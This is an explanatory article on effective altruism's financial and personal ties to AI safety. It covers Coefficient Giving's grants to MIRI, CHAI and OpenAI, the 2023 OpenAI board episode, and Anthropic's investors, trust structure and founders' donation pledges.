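# Effective altruism's ties to AI safety organizations, labs and funding

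## Effective altruism, AI safety and the funders that connect them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose the causes, donations and careers that do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from AI systems, though people in and around EA mostly use the term for preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The movement and the field began separately. Since the mid-2010s, EA donors have paid for much of AI safety, and a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has directed most of their money.

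### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists try to compare causes before they commit to one, whereas many donors pick a cause because it has touched their own lives. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes using three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar should go further where there are few others. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can add to progress. Lead poisoning scores well on all three. It contributes to around a million deaths a year, yet until 2024 it drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, less than 1% of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. It is also tractable, since blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric.

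AI risk is harder to score, because nobody can observe how often AI causes human extinction. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made today, often raises its ranking. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Suppose that the same sum of money could either prevent that many deaths or lower the chance of extinction from AI by one in ten thousand. About eight billion people are alive, so the AI option saves 800,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 10,000), slightly more than the malaria option. If survival would also allow 100 billion people to be born later, the AI option gains another 10 million expected lives, bringing its total to more than seventeen times that of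 the malaria option.

The conclusion depends on the one in ten thousand figure, which is made up. If the money reduced the risk by less than about six in a million, spending on malaria would again do more good, even with all the future people counted. One can resist the conclusion by denying that people who may never exist should count like the living, or by refusing to let a guessed probability outweigh deaths that bed nets are known to prevent. Longtermism is not strictly necessary, because someone who thinks the danger is large and near can reach the same ranking by counting only people now alive.

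Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful when a goal is as hard to measure as a lower chance of catastrophe, and relies more on intermediate goals and on comparing grants with one another. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who worked mostly on global health, writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed.

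The movement also still funds global health. Moore (2026), writing for Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, estimates that about half of the money moved by effective-giving organizations in 2025 went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics. Coefficient Giving directed roughly 50% to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health. Without Coefficient Giving, the catastrophic-risk share of the total drops to around 10%. Moore calls these estimates rough, and the data behind them are not public, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that EA's money for AI safety comes mainly through one institution and much less from the movement's ordinary donors. Coefficient Giving has also promised $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works on global health.

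### The field before EA money

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI in 2000, eleven years before EA had a name. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of such AI. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks, those of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term prospects.

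*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, recounts that a small group of private donors paid for this early work; the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor. The two institutes wrote most of the influential early texts and gave the field much of its vocabulary, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI system's openness to correction). In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The worry about AI therefore did not start with EA, but EA drew on some of the same circles, especially the "rationalists" who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing, so it is hard to say where one community stops and the other starts.

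Campos and Schiff also distinguish this field from AI ethics, a neighboring field that focuses on issues such as discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power. If AI ethics were counted as AI safety, EA donors' share of the funding would be smaller than the one calculated below.

### The EA funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of the foundation's partnership with GiveWell and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and the grantmaker's staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy changed its name on November 18, 2025 as part of an effort to bring in other donors, who can now pay into funds for particular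 causes. In 2025 other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organization directed, which leaves roughly four-fifths from Good Ventures.

That $1 billion, a record for one year, covers every cause from malaria to farm animals, as does the total since 2014, which Coefficient Giving put at over $5 billion in mid-2026. The sums for AI are smaller but have grown fast. Campos and Schiff, using Open Philanthropy's data, count $330 million in grants to the field by 2023, including grants to MIRI and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building for 2024 alone. (Field-building is spending to enlarge a research field, for example through courses, fellowships and new organizations.) Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports $351 million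 for 2025. The grantmaker therefore committed more in 2025 than in all the years to 2023 combined, although the categories may not match exactly.

Few people decide where this money goes. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. According to a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has also begun investing in for-profit AI companies. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid any suspicion that its AI policy grants serve a financial interest.

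Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for much of the second pool. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019, distributes his money by an unusual method called the S-process. Evaluators rank the applicants, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost according to how much each is giving away. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified recipients based on their websites, puts AI's share of the 2025 round at about 86%. The main round of 2026 recommended $63 million and combined money from the two largest names in EA-linked AI funding, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

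Much smaller grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Many went to individuals and to projects that had no other backer yet. The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many others now make AI safety grants, whereas few did in 2017, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. It also cited friction with the parent organization, which faced legal risk from some of the grants the lead manager liked best. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with about $1 million.

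Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of EA, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to make longtermist grants, including some for AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's leaders resigned and the fund began winding down, as Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reported. The departing team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised.

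### Money from outside EA

The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund records no AI safety grants from it in 2025 and expects about $250 million in 2026, but the foundation had not published a list of recipients by November 1. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million.

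Governments and companies often fund AI safety research together. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work in areas such as interpretability and control. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. But AI companies probably contribute most through salaries and computing for their own safety teams, spending that grants databases don't record.

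### How large is Coefficient Giving's share?

Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking and one of the funders, keeps a running count of philanthropic money for AI safety. The totals below are sums of its entries, many of which are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
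| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the philanthropic money in 2025, or $409 million of $566 million. The $409 million is Manifund's sum of two of the grantmaker's funds: $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from one that supports work on catastrophic risks more generally. Some of the $85 million is therefore not for AI, but the public grants database also leaves out some AI grants. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reports for technical safety, security and field-building lowers the share only to 69%. Other entries are less certain. Manifund estimated the Tactical Opportunities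 Fund's $15 million itself, and a little money is counted twice because some of these funders give to one another.

The share seems to be falling. The same calculation for 2026 gives 54%, which is probably too high because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion budget covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If $700 million of it went to AI, the share would be 45%. Grants are more reliable evidence than budgets, but they take longer to appear. By mid-October, the AI fund's public list showed $241 million for 2026, not including a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution. Together they come to about $400 million for AI alone, but the year was unfinished and other grants were still missing from the list.

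Counting governments and AI companies would lower Coefficient Giving's share more, but the figure for their combined spending on AI safety is missing. If they spent *X* million dollars in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share of all the money would be 409 ÷ (566 + *X*). That share would be half if *X* were $252 million, 38% at $500 million and 26% at $1 billion. These values of *X* are illustrations, not estimates, but company salaries alone could plausibly reach the first. Berger writes that safety staff at the big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year, and at $1 million each, about 250 people across all the companies would be enough, before counting computing costs or government grants. The 72% is therefore Coefficient Giving's share of the money open to groups that want to stay independent of both governments and AI companies, rather than its share of funding for all AI safety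 work. Those groups depend heavily on one grantmaker's judgment.

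## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, OpenAI and universities

Open Philanthropy published long explanations of how its staff decided on its early AI grants. A program officer investigated the organization and technical advisers judged its research. The staff then posted their reasons, disclosed personal relationships and set questions for a later review. Good Ventures, which paid for the grants, almost never turned down a recommendation in those years, according to a comment under *lukeprog’s Quick takes*, a thread by an Open Philanthropy staff member.

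### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, was at first one of MIRI's best-known critics. He raised some of his doubts with Jaan Tallinn in 2011 and set them out in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using MIRI's name at the time. MIRI hoped to work out a goal that would be safe to give to a superhuman AI. Karnofsky thought an AI built to pursue any such goal would be extremely dangerous, because the theory behind it might contain an undetected mistake. He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool" as opposed to an "agent". It would work like a navigation app, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. He objected that MIRI's disaster scenario needed many separate assumptions to be true at once. He also doubted the organization itself,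 which he thought had few accomplishments or impressive endorsements.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risk, though not about MIRI's research. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he explained that he had assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, probably including the tool idea, but hadn't bothered to state them. He gave up that assumption as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and heard reports of a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in 2015. A September 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also credits the institute with helping to win him over. In May 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's,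 within 20 years. He thought that was enough to justify funding a cause that few others were funding, even without proof that the danger was real.

Karnofsky's advisers on this judgment came largely from his own circle. In a passage quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he named those he had talked to most as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample of researchers. Open Philanthropy wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI had also contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk.

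### Five grants to MIRI

MIRI's research was theoretical and mostly done outside academia. Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge, so in 2016 its staff set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five recent results, four of them on "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Each of the four results that MIRI had written up was reviewed by two of four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano). Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

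With one clear exception, the reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought the research especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. That prediction makes the poor reviews less informative, although a weak applicant might have said the same.

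Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. They chose to give something partly because they might have misjudged the research, and few people were qualified to correct them. MIRI had also described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, had drawn other people into the field, and seemed especially well aligned with Open Philanthropy's values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and part of the grant was a kind of compensation for that. But Open Philanthropy's staff worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication style had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that MIRI had very little practical experience with machine learning. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was the largest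 it had ever received.

Open Philanthropy sharply increased its support for MIRI after about one year, although it had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an unnamed, highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it skeptical, but it now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

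Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* lists a small 2018 grant to MIRI for stipends to help programmers move into AI safety. The other four grants were for general support, meaning the recipient may spend the money on any of its work.

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated reasoning |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations about the research, outweighed by other benefits |
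| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive new review; still skeptical on balance |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | not stated | Help programmers leave their jobs for safety work |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; committee set the amount |
| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | | |

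The total is within $2,000 of the figure in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list from November 2021. It is nearly three times what MIRI had received from its next-largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning as its grants to MIRI grew. For the last two general support grants, a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the funder then averaged the votes, partly because it had struggled to decide how much each organization should get. Averaging reduces the influence of any one person's enthusiasm, but it leaves outsiders no single argument to check. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant, which was fifteen times the size of the first, in a few sentences.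 MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

MIRI announced that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. After Delo faced legal charges, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership, and Moskovitz and Tuna funded the whole grant instead.

The 2020 grant was also the last, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained why. MIRI had little need of another for the first few years. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and still had two years of reserves at the end of 2024. In 2023 it began turning to policy and public communication, and it did not know how many of its earlier funders would pay for that work. It now argues that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments suspend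 frontier AI research. Some critics of Open Philanthropy believe it would have refused MIRI another grant once MIRI had made this turn.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million donation from Moskovitz early in the year. That is more than any of the five grants, and almost three times the total that about 350 donors and a matching fund gave in MIRI's December fundraiser. MIRI names Moskovitz, not Coefficient Giving, as the donor, so the gift is weak evidence of what the grantmaker's staff now think of MIRI.

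### University groups and students

Open Philanthropy also paid for the academic work that it thought MIRI lacked. Its main academic grantee in AI alignment was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. CHAI studies, among other things, how an AI system could learn what people want while staying uncertain about it. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $5.6 million to launch in 2016 and about $11.4 million to continue in 2021, each over five years. The two grants total about $17 million, slightly more than MIRI received.

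In 2017 Open Philanthropy also funded several established machine learning groups. It gave $2.4 million for safety research by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, about $1.5 million to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, and about $1.3 million to Percy Liang at Stanford. Professors like these keep their jobs when a grant ends, so they depended on Open Philanthropy much less than MIRI's researchers did.

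The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, paid PhD students' tuition and living costs, supporting their careers more than particular results. Its first three classes had 25 students in total and cost about $5.8 million, or roughly $230,000 per student.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its largest university grant, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank that advises on the security implications of AI and other technologies. That is more than MIRI, CHAI, the three machine learning groups and those fellows received together.

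### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million general support grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

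Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for its OpenAI grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Its staff wanted to be close to one of the few companies or nonprofits working toward transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such organizations could give safety researchers good jobs and make their concerns more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The grant also fit a suspicion that had counted against MIRI, whose reviewers suspected that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning.

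Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant partly by the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, in which case OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This reasoning is evidence against the charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the funder's AI spending rested on a belief that such AI was more than 30 years away. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had other large sources of money, so it would not become dependent on the grant.

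Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgment, but it did not make that judgment more independent. The write-up describes visits to OpenAI and talks with its leaders, other organizations and the technical advisers. It mentions no commissioned outside reviews like those MIRI went through for a grant one-sixtieth the size, and it does not say that anyone recused themselves from the decision.

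### Did the grant help OpenAI more than it helped safety?

Critics objected at once. Some people thought a board seat was a bargain at 3% of the roughly $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued the opposite. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely approval from a funder that other donors trusted on AI safety. If the sum did matter, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that Hoffman believed was making AI more dangerous. Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and didn't need anyone's approval, and that pledged money is not the same as money received.

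The second reply was right, which makes the other half of Hoffman's dilemma harder to dismiss. OpenAI has since said its nonprofit actually received about $130.5 million in donations. By that figure, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 23% of the total rather than 3%.

Defenders of the grant argue that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, probably by going back to its other donors or setting up its for-profit company before 2019, and so would have developed AI about as fast. Skeptics ask why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had such easy alternatives. Defenders reply that young companies routinely give seats to large backers. Another concern is that this kind of research depends on luck, so even replaceable money might have helped at the right moment by letting OpenAI run more expensive experiments before it had to impress new investors. Given OpenAI's prominent backers, someone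 else would probably have covered most of the gap, so the grant is unlikely to have sped up AI development a lot, though it may have sped it up a little.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant partly by whether OpenAI remained among the leading AI groups, which it plainly has. Another question was whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, but there is little public evidence on this. People sympathetic to the grant say that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that confidentiality prevents a fuller account. OpenAI did publish influential alignment research in those years, including work by Christiano and Amodei on training AI from human preferences, but both already worked there when the grant began. Open Philanthropy also asked how well it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about AI risk, and by early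 2021 Amodei and Christiano had both left.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant more deeply at the end of the three years and consider renewing it. It did not renew the grant and does not seem to have published such a review. Its staff were right about how important OpenAI would become, but they have not shown that the board seat gave them the influence they were paying for.

### The OpenAI board after Karnofsky

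Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined the board later that year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

On November 17, 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. EA ties help explain how Toner and McCauley became directors, but they are a poor explanation of why all four voted as they did, though many commentators saw the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists. Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman alone, and the other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable role in EA organizations. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later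 testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Toner has said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, published in March 2024, also attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to a dispute about product safety.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats. Open Philanthropy had made its 2017 grant on the premise that a board seat would bring influence over a leading AI developer. In 2023 a majority of the board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not uphold the decision against opposition from the company's staff and its largest investor.

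Christiano, one of the people named in the 2017 disclosure, has since gained a say at OpenAI. In 2026 he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the largest of the new AI safety funders.

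## Anthropic's founders, investors and charitable pledges

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has closer ties to EA than any other leading AI company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. EA donors provided much of its early capital. The founders have pledged far more money to charity than Coefficient Giving has ever directed, and some of it may go to groups that judge whether Anthropic's models are safe.

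### Are the founders effective altruists?

Dario Amodei got involved with GiveWell in 2008, according to a New York Times investigation of November 5, 2026, which *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) summarizes from a hostile point of view. In 2010, Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked to prevent tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He first leaned toward the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, but he later changed his mind. In 2026, a former White House official cited the post as an example of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

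Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on an EA forum. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the 67th. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers that he and Amodei spent a car ride as doctoral students discussing how to find the charitable causes that could do the most good.

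The personal ties are mainly through Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed his closeness to the Amodeis in its 2017 grant to OpenAI. He and Daniela Amodei married, and their wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". He joined Anthropic in 2025. Chris Olah, another co-founder, was one of Karnofsky's early advisers on AI. The Times also reported that other co-founders took a strong interest in EA when they lived together in San Francisco.

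Living near effective altruists doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, often visited the house that the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. He knew Daniela Amodei from the payments company Stripe, but hardly anyone counts him as part of the movement.

Both Amodeis reject the label. In 2023 Dario said he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela told Wired that she was not the expert on EA, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz finds these statements absurd. Dario's is easy to reconcile with the record, since a person can accept many of EA's ideas, and even sign a giving pledge, without adopting the name. Daniela's is harder to reconcile with the wedding website, although her views may have changed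 in the eight years between the two. Bankman-Fried's fraud had also made the label embarrassing by the time they spoke, so both had a reason to drop it whether or not their views had changed.

The evidence suggests that Dario Amodei sympathizes with effective altruism and that Daniela Amodei was enthusiastic about it in the past. It is weaker for most of the other founders. How the founders use their money should be better evidence of their ties to the movement than the labels they choose.

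### The early investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, of which FTX provided about $500 million. FTX's investment was for profit and separate from the FTX Future Fund's grants.

After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy sold its stake in Anthropic, roughly 8%, in 2024. *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor guide from Augment, gives a reported price of $884 million for the first and larger block of shares. A second sale brought in about $450 million more. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, and EA causes received none. Eight percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $120 billion, though FTX's percentage would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares. If the managers had kept the shares, creditors would still have had the first claim.

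Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it, their spokesperson said. That removes a personal financial motive for favoring Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell which causes benefit when the shares rise. It is less clear what Tallinn has done with his shares.

The first two rounds raised $704 million in total, some of it from investors with no link to EA. That is about half a percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The early money mattered more than this percentage suggests, because it paid for the company's research before there were products to sell. But the small percentage does help explain why the early investors have little influence over Anthropic today. The largest outside shareholders are now Amazon,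 with 14.6%, and Google, with 13.4%, and their shares carry no vote on general matters.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that investors would not control the company. The trust owns a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, according to the company's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment.

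Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the seven founders control that vote through a company they own. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders still cannot fill the whole board, because the trust's four seats are outside the general vote.

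All five of the first trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, had some connection to EA or its funders:

| First trustee | Connection |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had recommended |
| Zach Robinson | Head of a charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later the Centre's own chief executive |
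| Paul Christiano | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy paid to launch |

Only Shah remains, as chair. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Stubbs, the security expert Richard Fontaine, and Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. One seat was empty when Anthropic went public. By October, the trust had elected three directors: Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of the three made his career in EA. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

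The trust also has less power than one might expect from its four seats. Anthropic's employees received a class of stock with voting rights only on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. OpenAI's board found in 2023 that it could not dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, and Anthropic's staff have some of that power in writing. Before the debut, loops (2026) also complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check what rules bound the trustees.

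EA's influence over the company today therefore depends much more on the founders' own convictions than on the trust or the early investors.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a record for a stock market debut. The seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. At that price, the founders' shares would be worth $140 billion in total (112 ÷ 0.8), an average of $20 billion each, and they would keep $28 billion among them.

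The founders have pledged about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, which Pollard puts at more than $8 billion. The ratio is about twenty-two using the more cautious total of over $5 billion that Coefficient Giving reported in mid-2026. The pledge's value changes with the share price. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, which added roughly $8 billion to the pledge, about as much as Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years by Pollard's figure.

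The founders' pledge is so far only a promise, with no money set aside in a fund, and they do not seem to have published a deadline, a list of recipients or any terms that would let a charity enforce it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". EA organizations previously made plans around Bankman-Fried's fortune shortly before it disappeared. Anthropic differs from FTX in having real revenue and a public share price, but the value of a pledge in shares still depends on their price when someone sells them.

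### The employee donation match

Anthropic matches employees' stock donations with its own stock, and about half of its staff take part. The terms depend on when a person joined, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. For staff hired by 2024, Anthropic gives three shares for each share donated, on up to half of their stock. It matches later hires' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their stock. Olson also reports the 3-to-1 rate for early staff.

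Suppose that an early and a recent employee each hold $10 million in stock, and that each donates as much as Anthropic will match.

| | Hired by 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee's gift | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic's match | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| **Total for charity** | **$20 million** | **$5 million** |
| Stock the employee keeps | $5 million | $7.5 million |

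The early employee sends four times as much to charity as the recent one, and twice the value of his or her original stock. Before tax, each dollar that reaches charity costs the early employee 25 cents and the recent one 50 cents. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the rest, because their stakes shrink when the company issues or gives away stock. The match cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which used the company's filing.

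The match offers better terms to early staff, which gives extra weight to donations from people who joined when Anthropic was small and closest to EA. Some of them may have felt pressure to give. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) describes a former employee who remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares.

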